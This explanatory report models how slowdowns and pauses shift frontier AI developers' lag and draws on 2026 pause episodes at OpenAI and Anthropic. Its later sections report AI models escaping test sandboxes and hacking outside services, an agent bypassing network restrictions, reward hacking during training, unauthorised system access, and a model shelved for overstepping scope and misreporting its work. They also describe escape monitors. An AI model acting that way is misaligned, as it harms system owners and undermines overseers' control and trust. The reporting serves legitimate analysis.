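# How a percentage slowdown affects a frontier AI developer's competitive position over time

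## What does it mean for a developer to progress 10% more slowly?

A frontier AI developer is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. In late 2026, the clearest examples are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are months behind.

Frontier AI developers often overtake one another. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led its index of model capability for roughly a year after March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. In November 2026, Anthropic took first place from Google on another index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. When leads are this short, a modest difference in the pace of improvement can matter.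 A company may still choose to progress more slowly, for example by moving researchers from capability work to safety.

Developers make models more capable by training them with more computing power (compute), finding better algorithms, and improving the data and training methods. Compute is the easiest of these to measure. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The other inputs are harder to separate. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of research and heavy investment in pre-training (learning from very large datasets), reinforcement learning (practice on tasks, with rewards for success) and alignment (making the model behave as its developer intends).

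### Two scales for capability

A rate of progress needs a scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI derives from the model's results on many benchmarks, that is, standardised sets of test problems. A newsletter writer, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method behind it. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, each model has a capability C, and a statistical procedure picks the values that best reproduce all the observed scores at once. In simplified form:

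expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope measures how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar capability.

The zero point and units of Epoch's index are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so it is meaningless to call a model "10% less capable" because its score is 10% lower. Differences between scores are meaningful because the scale is linear, and ten points should represent an equally impressive step anywhere on it. Percentage changes in how fast scores rise are also meaningful, so the index can be used to define a slowdown.

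In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the best ECI score has risen in a nearly straight line by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's calculation from data as of 1 September 2026. The best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in mid-September, almost exactly on that 14-point line, and extending the line to mid-November gives about 168.

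A slowdown, s, is the fraction by which a developer progresses more slowly than its rivals. If the rivals gain 14 points a year, a developer with a 10% slowdown (s = 0.1) gains 12.6. With a 5% slowdown it gains 13.3, and with a 50% slowdown it gains 7, which is still slightly faster than the frontier advanced before reasoning models.

The second scale is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. Time horizons grow exponentially, and scaling01 puts the doubling time for software engineering at about four months. The ECI gives a similar figure. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year means a doubling every 4.3 months.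 A 10% slowdown stretches a doubling time of 4 months to about 4.4. The ratio between the developer's time horizon and its rivals' changes over time, so a 10% slowdown does not mean that its models handle tasks 10% shorter than theirs.

Both scales have weaknesses that matter when measuring small slowdowns. Epoch fits the ECI jointly to all its data, so old scores change when new results arrive. Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.1 in the September data and 154.0 in the table that accompanies Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The two scores differ by 0.9 points, while a 10% slowdown reduces a developer's progress by only 1.4 points over a year. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which inflates the models' scores.

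A single number also hides differences between fields. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Whether OpenAI was ahead therefore depended on the work a customer had in mind. The same pattern appeared with GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first on their own benchmark but called it bad at software engineering.

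Benchmark scores also overstate what models can do in a job. Test designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and they often calibrate difficulty against earlier AI systems rather than people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% on tasks from Epoch's regular work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these two newer models also fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A gap of a few index points may therefore make little difference to a customer, or a large one if it determines whether a model can finish a task unaided.

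The time horizon is easier to interpret, but it is measured mostly on software tasks. It also requires tasks long enough that the best models fail them, and tasks that take a skilled person days are slow and expensive to build.

### How to measure a lag

The lag, L, is how far a developer is behind its rivals, in months or years of progress at their current rate. If D now stands for the gap in index points and g for the rivals' gain per year, then L = D / g. L depends heavily on g. A gap of 6 points was a full year's progress at the pace of the non-reasoning models, but is about five months' progress at the pace since then.

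Two models from April 2026 illustrate the definition. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, with an ECI of 155.9, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, with an ECI of 161.7. The table gives Opus 4.7's lag on 23 April. The lag is an example calculation from Epoch's scores and trend line, not a published finding.

| Way of stating the lag | Result |
|---|---|
| Gap in index points | 5.8 points |
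| The same gap at 14 points a year | 5.0 months |
| Time since the next frontier model above (GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.2, 5 February 2026) | 2.5 months |
| Time since the next frontier model below (GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1, 11 December 2025) | 4.4 months |
| Time since the frontier's trend line passed 155.9 (about 5 January 2026) | 3.5 months |
| Ratio of time horizons, at 5 points per doubling | about 2.2 to 1 |

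The lag estimates range from two and a half to five months because companies release models intermittently. No earlier frontier model scored exactly 155.9, so an observer has to use either the next model above, which gives too short a lag, or the next model below, which gives too long a lag. The direct comparison gives the longest lag because GPT-5.5 Pro scored 1.6 points above the frontier's trend when it came out.

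Measurement error adds to this. Epoch's 90% interval for Opus 4.7 runs from 154.1 to 157.7, a width equal to about three months of frontier progress. The interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, from 159.0 to 164.9, does not overlap with it, so there is little doubt that GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead, but the size of its lead is much less certain.

A single large release can also change a developer's lag overnight. The best ECI score rose only from 150.0 to 150.3 between August and mid-November 2025, then Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1 on 18 November. A developer whose best model scored 149 would have been about one month behind on 17 November and three and a half months behind the next day, without any change in its own work.

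scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line to each side's releases and compare the lines. This method treats leader and follower alike, and it shows whether the gap is growing or shrinking, which is what anyone studying a slowdown needs to know. It has a cost: a fitted line smooths over real breaks in the trend, and over a short period one model can tilt it. With Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic launched in April 2026, scaling01 found Anthropic gaining 25 points a year; without it, 18.1. OpenAI gained 14.3. On those figures OpenAI's slowdown relative to Anthropic was either 43% or 21%, and yet OpenAI had the highest-scoring model on the index in September. Nobody could pick out a 10% slowdown from a year or two of releases that scatter this widely.

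All the lags in the table look backward: they count the time since the frontier stood where the follower stands now. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach today's frontier, and it depends on the follower's own rate:

forward-looking lag = D / ((1 − s) × g)

For the 5.8-point gap, this gives 5.0 months if both developers progress equally fast, 5.5 months if the follower is 10% slower, and 9.9 months if it is 50% slower. The two kinds of lag can differ widely in practice. Chinese developers are about six months behind looking back and eleven looking forward, based on scaling01's trend lines. L denotes the backward-looking lag, which is more reliable because it needs no forecast.

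A constant lag in time can mean a constant gap in index points but a growing gap in hours. Suppose a follower stays exactly four months behind while time horizons double every four months. The leader's horizon is always twice the follower's, but if the follower starts at one hour and the leader at two, a year later they are at eight and sixteen. Whether the follower is "falling further behind" depends on whether customers and governments care about the ratio or about the particular tasks that only the leader's model can do.

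### What counts as slowing down

A developer's position depends only on how fast it progresses relative to its rivals. If every developer slows by 10%, each keeps its place, and the whole field reaches any given level of capability later. A developer can also become slower relative to its rivals without changing its own pace. For example, one that kept gaining 6 points a year after September 2024, while the frontier sped up to 14, would have had a slowdown of 57%.

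A lower rate of progress adds to a developer's lag for as long as it lasts, whereas a one-off delay adds to it only once. A developer that stops for two months and then resumes its former pace will still be two months behind where it would have been three years later, provided that the pause had no further effects. People often call both "slowing down", but a long enough period at a slightly lower rate will put a developer further behind than a short pause.

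Input diversion, written x, is the share of research compute or staff that a developer moves from capability work to something else. It can differ from the slowdown, s. Diverting 10% of compute may slow progress by well under 10%, because sensible managers will cut their least promising experiments first. The slowdown may exceed 10% if capability work depends on the people who are moved. Some of the diverted effort may also improve the product, since customers value a model that follows instructions reliably.

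A delayed release may not slow a developer's progress. If a developer finishes a model on schedule but holds it back for three months, its public scores will lag by three months, even though its own researchers could use the model throughout. According to scaling01, for example, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April, although they may have been using a different version. The difference between delaying a release and delaying progress matters more now that AI systems help to build their successors. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites an estimate by METR that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate refers to an internal model, "Model 4", whereas the released Mythos 5.2 is a variant of "Model 3", though the two are reasonably close in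 capability.

Including unreleased or restricted models also changes the April comparison. Anthropic had a better model than Opus 4.7, called Mythos Preview. scaling01 estimates its ECI at 161, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. That would put Anthropic less than one point behind GPT-5.5 Pro, or under a month, and possibly ahead. OpenAI may also have had stronger unreleased models, so this comparison covers only each company's best known model.

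## How far behind does a given slowdown leave a developer if nothing else changes?

The simplest case has two developers that start level. One keeps up the frontier's pace of g index points a year, and the other progresses more slowly by a constant fraction s. After t years the faster developer has gained g × t points and the slower one (1 − s) × g × t, so the gap between them is:

D = s × g × t

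Dividing the gap by g gives the lag:

L = s × t

A developer that runs 10% slow falls behind by a tenth of the time that passes, however fast the frontier moves. Epoch AI once estimated that the frontier advanced about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. A 10% slowdown would have put a developer another 1.2 months behind each year in both periods, but the gap it added each year would have risen from 0.8 points to 1.5.

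The table shows the lag in months. Its figures, and the others in this section calculated from the formula, are illustrative and not published findings.

| Slowdown | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 50% | 6 | 12 | 18 |

At 1%, three years of running slow cost about eleven days. At 50% they cost a year and a half.

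### The same lags in index points and time horizons

The gap in ECI points is the lag in years multiplied by the current frontier rate of 14 points a year. A developer that lags by L months has the time horizon its rivals had L months ago. If the rivals' horizon doubles every T months, it is now 2^(L/T) times as long as the slower developer's. The next table uses T = 4 months.

| Slowdown | ECI gap, 1 year | ECI gap, 3 years | Horizon ratio, 1 year | Horizon ratio, 3 years |
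|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14 | 0.42 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 5% | 0.7 | 2.1 | 1.11 | 1.37 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 4.2 | 1.23 | 1.87 |
| 25% | 3.5 | 10.5 | 1.68 | 4.76 |
| 50% | 7 | 21 | 2.83 | 22.6 |

A 10% slowdown produces a gap of 1.4 points in a year. That is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) in the scores that Epoch AI used for its trend line. Their 90% intervals overlap almost completely, so the scores don't establish which model is more capable. A gap of 21 points, by contrast, is the difference between o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, and Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released 20 months later.

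Epoch also publishes a band around its trend line that should contain the next frontier model's score with 90% probability. For 1 January 2027, the lower edge of the band is 3.7 points below the line. A developer that started on the line and ran 10% slow would take about 2.7 years to fall that far, and until then its scores could be mistaken for normal variation around the trend. A developer running 50% slow would take a little over six months.

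The formula describes a smooth average, but a developer's public lag rises and falls with its releases. Its best public model does not improve between releases, so the lag grows by a month every month, then drops when a better model comes out. Google's best score on the index was 154.6 from 19 February 2026, when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, until 13 August, when Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 157.1. Measured against the trend line, Google's lag was 2.6 months on the day of the February release, grew to 8.3 months by the day before the August release, and then fell to 6.2 months.

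Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the slowdown, s, as the growth in the lag divided by the time it took. Google's lag grew by 3.6 months between two releases 5.7 months apart, which makes s about 63%. This estimate is weak because it rests on only two models. The second is from Google's lighter Flash line, so the estimate may reflect what Google chose to release more than how fast its research was going.

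### Why the same lag is both steady and compounding

A 10% slowdown adds 1.2 months of lag each year. However, the ratio of the unslowed developer's time horizon to the slowed developer's compounds. If horizons double every four months, the ratio is 1.23 after one year, 1.52 after two and 1.87 after three. The ratio doubles every T / s months, where T is the doubling time of horizons in months and s is the slowdown as a fraction, so it doubles every 40 months at a 10% slowdown and every 8 months at 50%.

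The gap grows faster when measured in hours of time horizon than in calendar time. Suppose both developers start with a time horizon of one hour and one of them runs 10% slow. After a year the horizons are 8 hours and 6.5 hours. After two years they are 64 and 42, and after three they are 512 and 274. The gap grows from an hour and a half after the first year to about 240 hours after the third, while the lag in calendar time only triples.

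The two descriptions agree because one scale is the logarithm of the other. Epoch AI took the logarithm of METR's time horizons before comparing them with its own index, which put the horizons on a roughly linear scale. This works only because horizons have grown exponentially. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. If horizons grew linearly, a fixed lag would mean a fixed difference in hours, and the ratio between the two horizons would shrink towards one.

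The ratio compounds because everyone's horizons do. In the basic case, falling behind does not slow the developer any further. If it did, the lag in months would also grow faster and faster. To tell which kind of compounding is at work, one can plot the lag in months and check whether the line is straight or bends upwards.

The ratios are less certain than the lags because they also depend on the doubling time. METR (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 197 days for the whole series since 2019. METR later corrected a mistake in its method, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the corrected figure since 2023 as 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158). Across that interval, the ratio after three years is 1.6 to 2.1 for a 10% slowdown and 11 to 38 for a 50% slowdown, so the 22.6 in the table is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate.

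METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Developers that started at one hour would pass 16 hours within a year and a half, and the best models of 2026 have already reached it. The three-year ratios therefore extrapolate well beyond what METR can currently test.

Benchmark horizons may also not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares them with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the models handled tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

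A discrepancy of that kind would cancel out of the ratio between two developers' horizons if it were the same for both. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied, and this matters more for the comparison. If horizons on real work doubled only once a year, for example, three years at a 10% slowdown would give a ratio of 1.23 instead of 1.87, though the lag would still be 3.6 months.

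### How long a lead lasts

A developer that is ahead can afford to run slow for a while. If it starts with a lead of L₀ and progresses more slowly than its rivals by a fraction s, the lead after t years is L₀ − s × t, and it reaches zero when:

t = L₀ / s

A three-month lead thus lasts 30 months at a 10% slowdown, 12 months at 25% and 6 months at 50%. Three months is long by recent standards, and close to OpenAI's lead with o1. A one-year lead, like GPT-4's, would last ten years at 10% and two years at 50%.

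A developer can also work backwards from the lead it wants to keep. If it is three months ahead and wants to be at least one month ahead a year from now, it can lose two months over those twelve, which allows a slowdown of 17%.

A small error in measuring a lead becomes a large error in estimating how long it will last, because the formula divides the lead by the slowdown, s. GPT-6 Astra's two-point ECI advantage over Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 was worth 1.7 months at the frontier's pace, so OpenAI could have run 10% slower than Anthropic for 17 months before losing it. If the true advantage was only one point, OpenAI would have had less than nine months, and the uncertainty in individual ECI scores is wider than one point.

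### A lasting slowdown and a one-off delay

A one-off delay, by contrast, leaves a fixed lag. After a two-month pause, the ratio of time horizons also stays fixed, at 1.41 if the doubling time is four months.

A slowdown of a fraction s sets a developer back as much as a P-month delay after P / s months. To match a two-month pause, a 5% slowdown takes 40 months, a 10% slowdown takes 20, and a 50% slowdown takes 4. Whether the slowdown or the pause sets a developer back more therefore depends on the period considered. A 10% slowdown loses 1.2 months over one year, which is less than the two-month pause, but 3.6 months over three years, which is nearly twice as much.

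A temporary slowdown leaves a developer with a fixed lag. If it runs 10% slower than its rivals for one year and then returns to their pace, it stays 1.2 months behind, as if it had stopped work for 36 days. Matching their pace stops the lag from growing, but to close it, the developer has to progress faster than its rivals. A company that lost three months by running 25% slower for a year would need two and a half years at 10% above its rivals' pace to catch up.

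### When did rivals have this level, and when will the slower developer have theirs?

The lag L looks backward. The forward-looking lag, the wait until the slower developer reaches its rivals' present level, is the gap divided by the slower developer's own rate, (1 − s) × g. With a gap of s × g × t, that comes to:

s × t / (1 − s)

A slowed developer's lag can be measured as the time since its rivals reached its current level, or as the time it will need to reach theirs. For small slowdowns the two are almost the same. After three years at a 10% slowdown, the first is 3.6 months and the second is 4 months. At 25% they are 9 and 12 months, and at 50% they are 18 and 36 months. By the time a developer slowed by 50% reaches its rivals' current level, they will be three years ahead by the first measure.

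A customer choosing between two products cares mainly about the backward figure, which is how dated the slower developer's model is. The forward figure matters for any single capability that changes what a company or a government can do. If the rivals will reach such a capability in three years, a developer running 10% slow will then be without it for another four months, and one running 50% slow for another three years.

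### What the basic case leaves out

The formula holds only if the slower developer learns nothing from its rivals and loses no revenue, compute or staff by falling behind. Copying or buying rivals' methods, or rediscovering them with less work, would keep the lag below s × t. Losing revenue, compute or staff would push it above s × t. Both effects probably operate at once, so s × t is a baseline, and the actual lag could be smaller or larger.

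The remaining assumption is that rivals keep their rate and do not respond to the slowdown. Some evidence suggests that at least one developer has recently sped up. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a METR investigation which found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. Naam points out that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from catching up with the frontier. Epoch's public trend still fits a straight line, but unlike METR's estimate, it does not include unreleased models.

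If the frontier did speed up by that factor, a slower developer's lag would depend on whether it sped up too. Suppose a developer starts out 10% slower than its rivals, which gain 14 points in the first year and 26.6 in the second. If it also accelerates and stays 10% slower, it is 4.1 points behind after two years, compared with 2.8 if the frontier had not sped up. Its lag is only 1.8 months instead of 2.4, however, because the rivals now gain points faster. If it instead continues at 12.6 points a year, it is 53% slower than its rivals in the second year and ends that year 15.4 points, or about seven months, behind.

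## How much do safety measures and pauses slow a developer down?

A developer's slowdown results from decisions to move compute or researchers to safety work, stop certain training runs, or hold back a model. A developer that moves 20% of its research effort to safety is initially less than 20% slower. If its resources keep growing, its lag eventually stops increasing.

### From diverted input to lost progress

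Economists who study growth often describe research with an equation of this form:

rate of progress = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of capability, measured on a scale that, like time horizons, grows exponentially. The rate of progress is the percentage growth of A, which corresponds to index points per year. R is research input (compute and staff combined), and θ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra input raises the rate of progress. When λ is below 1, doubling the input less than doubles the rate, partly because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) determines how much harder further progress becomes as capability rises.

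A developer that diverts a share x of its input keeps 1 − x for capability work, which multiplies its initial rate of progress by (1 − x)^λ. If λ is 0.5 and the developer diverts 20%, the multiplier is √0.8 ≈ 0.894, so progress initially slows by about 11%. The table gives the initial slowdown for other values. These figures and all results from the equation below are illustrative.

| Input diverted | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
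|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 20% | 5% | 11% | 15% | 20% |
| 50% | 16% | 29% | 41% | 50% |

The value 0.5 is an assumption, and the true value for frontier AI research is hard to estimate. In the equation, capability grows in the long run at λ/β times the growth rate of inputs, so a steady trend in capability is enough to estimate only the ratio of the two exponents. Estimating each one separately would require a sudden change in inputs and a good measure of progress before and after it.

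Companies have better data on activity than on progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. But OpenAI's available compute had also grown, and the company warned that easily counted outputs such as code have an uncertain relationship to research progress. An estimate of λ based on such counts would be uncertain for the same reason.

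The equation also combines compute and staff, so a 20% diversion means 20% of both. A developer that diverts 20% of its researchers but keeps all its compute on capability work should usually slow down less, unless those researchers were the bottleneck.

### Why a constant diversion leaves a bounded lag

Suppose every developer's inputs grow from outside at a rate n, whatever its position in the race. One developer diverts a constant share x. At any moment, its remaining capability input equals what its rivals had some time earlier, when their whole budget was smaller. That interval is:

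L = −ln(1 − x) / n

If inputs triple every year, n is ln 3, or about 1.1. A developer that diverts 20% of its input then has the input its rivals had 2.4 months earlier, and this interval remains 2.4 months as both budgets triple each year. The developer's lag in progress grows at first but levels off as it approaches 2.4 months, because the progress made before the diversion becomes a small part of the total and the rest follows its rivals' history with that delay.

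The next table shows how the lag grows, in months, for λ = 0.5 and inputs that triple every year. It assumes that all the developers started at the same level and had been progressing steadily.

| Input diverted | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 7.6 |

The formula for the long-run lag doesn't include λ or β, so a developer can estimate the lag a diversion will eventually cause without knowing how strongly returns diminish. λ affects only how quickly the lag approaches its limit. After three years, a 20% diversion has caused a lag of 1.4 months if λ is 0.25 and 2.3 months if λ is 1.

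This result differs from the basic formula, L = s × t, because the formula assumes a constant slowdown, which adds to the lag without end. With a constant diversion, the slowdown shrinks over time. The developer starts out 11% slower, but as it falls behind, it works at a lower level of capability, where progress is easier, so its rate gradually returns to that of its rivals.

To stay 10% slower year after year, the developer would have to divert a growing share of its inputs. With λ = 0.5 and inputs tripling, that share would be 19% at the start, 27% after one year and 42% after three. A permanent 10% slowdown is therefore a much larger sacrifice than a permanent 10% diversion. Over three years, the slowdown sets the developer back 3.6 months, compared with less than one month for the diversion.

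The lag has a limit only because inputs keep growing. If they only doubled each year, a 20% diversion would cause a lag of 3.9 months in the long run. If they stopped growing, the same diversion would make the lag grow without limit, by about 1.3 months every year, as in the basic formula. The limit also disappears if falling behind reduces the developer's own inputs, which a later section covers.

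The lag from a one-off delay shrinks over time in this model too. Suppose a developer stops completely for two weeks while its compute and staff keep growing. When it resumes, it has as much input as its rivals and slightly easier problems to solve, so it regains some ground. Under the same assumptions, the two-week lag shrinks to about eight days after a year and three days after three years. The basic case, which keeps the lag fixed, is therefore a cautious estimate of how far a pause sets a developer back.

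### OpenAI's pauses

The first large test of these ideas came in July 2026. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test that month and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and four other services. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran the isolated software environments used in training. It soon restored the service with tighter restrictions, but compute for reinforcement learning (RL) fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

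OpenAI also stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stresses that this was not a pause on all research, training or products. The company's largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) dates the restart of the large run to 28 August, so the hold lasted at most 39 days if it began no earlier than 20 July. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

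A second restriction overlapped with the first. On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach the Critical cybersecurity level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI required all work on Astra to move to more secure environments and delayed the model's release. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing its own model over cyber concerns. By 1 September OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release. The original release date was unclear, so nobody outside the company can say how much later Astra reached customers.

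Under the Astra restriction, the number of GPUs (AI chips) allocated to RL on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August, according to OpenAI. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Based on those figures, Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of these GPUs, and the total allocation fell by only about 2%.

That 2% is a poor measure of lost progress. It leaves out the earlier and sharper fall after 20 July. The chips also moved to work that researchers had ranked lower, since otherwise they would already have been doing it. And from 20 July to 6 August, most of the GPUs used for Astra-class RL experiments were running tests of safety and security improvements, which do not necessarily contribute to capability.

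The September pause was shorter but broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that OpenAI stopped the run, then suspended all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and several misconfigurations, which OpenAI fixed.

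The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI permanently abandoned the run in which the incident occurred, so it lost whatever it had spent on that run. It also barred its training from the internet after the pause, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That could make it harder to train models on tasks that need live information, though OpenAI was already using a stored copy of the web for the task that led to the incident.

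In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Shelving GPT-6.1 therefore delayed customers' access to an improved Astra by less than two months.

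The wait is little evidence of OpenAI's research pace, because the company kept developing and releasing other models. In late October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model for operating desktop software. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) cites OpenAI's claim that Terra matched GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. OpenAI still recommended GPT-6 Astra for the hardest coding work. A customer with a lot of routine work may have gained more from Terra than it lost by waiting for the new Astra.

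### Anthropic's quieter slowdowns

Anthropic made fewer announcements, but it also interrupted its work several times. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the first case, from February. Engineers noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was learning to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks properly. They discarded three days of RL training and restarted from an earlier version of the model.

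In April Anthropic froze changes to its production RL environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, for about a month. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them. Its staff rebuilt the system and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could obtain by cheating. Anthropic does not describe the freeze as a halt to training. Some of the work may have sped up later progress, because a model wastes compute when it practises on a broken task.

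Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily moved from pretraining or RL to safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its former work, and most had returned by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) presents the transfers alongside the company's response to security incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. According to Anthropic, the transfers were part of an effort that began in early April, so they were mostly over before the incidents were disclosed.

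This is the clearest recorded case of input diversion, but how much it slowed Anthropic down is unknown. The 150 were all product engineers, and Anthropic doesn't say how many researchers moved. Calculating x would require that number and the size of the research staff. Anthropic still released Claude Fable 5 in June, but without the transfers it might have released a better model, or the same one sooner.

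After the July incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. It used the time to build a system that detects and blocks escape attempts as they happen. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or a newer version of the detector.

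In mid-August, the two companies appeared to take opposite positions. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's statement, a few days earlier, that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. Anthropic's disclosure two weeks later made the difference look smaller, since each company had stopped some RL for weeks and continued much of its other work. To the extent that both slowed down at the same time, neither lost ground to the other, though both may have lost ground to Google and other developers.

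### How much time the pauses could have cost

A developer that stops all progress for two weeks loses 3.8% of a year. A partial pause of the same length loses at most that much, provided that work returns to normal afterwards. The table shows the same calculation for each interruption with a known length.

| Interruption | Length | Share of a year, if all progress had stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL on models intended for release | 2 weeks | 3.8% |
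| OpenAI: largest planned RL run | at most 39 days | 10.7% |
| OpenAI: most capable models, September | 11 days | 3.0% |
| Anthropic: discarded RL training | 3 days | 0.8% |
| Anthropic: freeze on environment changes | about a month | about 8% |

The rows overlap, so they cannot be added. OpenAI's two dated pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, total 25 days, or 6.8% of a year. If all its progress had stopped on those days, it would have fallen 0.8 months behind a rival that never paused. The loss from the pauses themselves was probably smaller, because other research continued during the first and some security testing continued during the second.

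The disruption around the pauses could have slowed OpenAI more than the pauses themselves. On 18 August, after the two-week pause, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to secure environments. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had caused great cost and delays to frontier research, but it did not quantify either. An estimate of the slowdown based only on the announced dates would omit these delays and the September run that OpenAI abandoned.

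A pause can also keep some researchers from leaving. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued to Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without one. Several senior safety staff had already left. If Freedman is right, the fair way to estimate how much the pause slowed OpenAI is to compare it with an OpenAI that kept training with fewer people. Nobody has measured how many researchers stayed because of the pause.

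The developers supplied all the dates and compute figures for these episodes. Neither company has published an estimate of how many index points or days of research progress it lost. The loss can't be estimated from public capability scores either, because a loss of a few weeks is smaller than the usual scatter between releases.

### The running cost of monitoring and security

Monitoring is the only recurring safety measure with a published estimate of its overhead. In OpenAI's new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the compute used to run models, including during RL), though this varies substantially between workloads.

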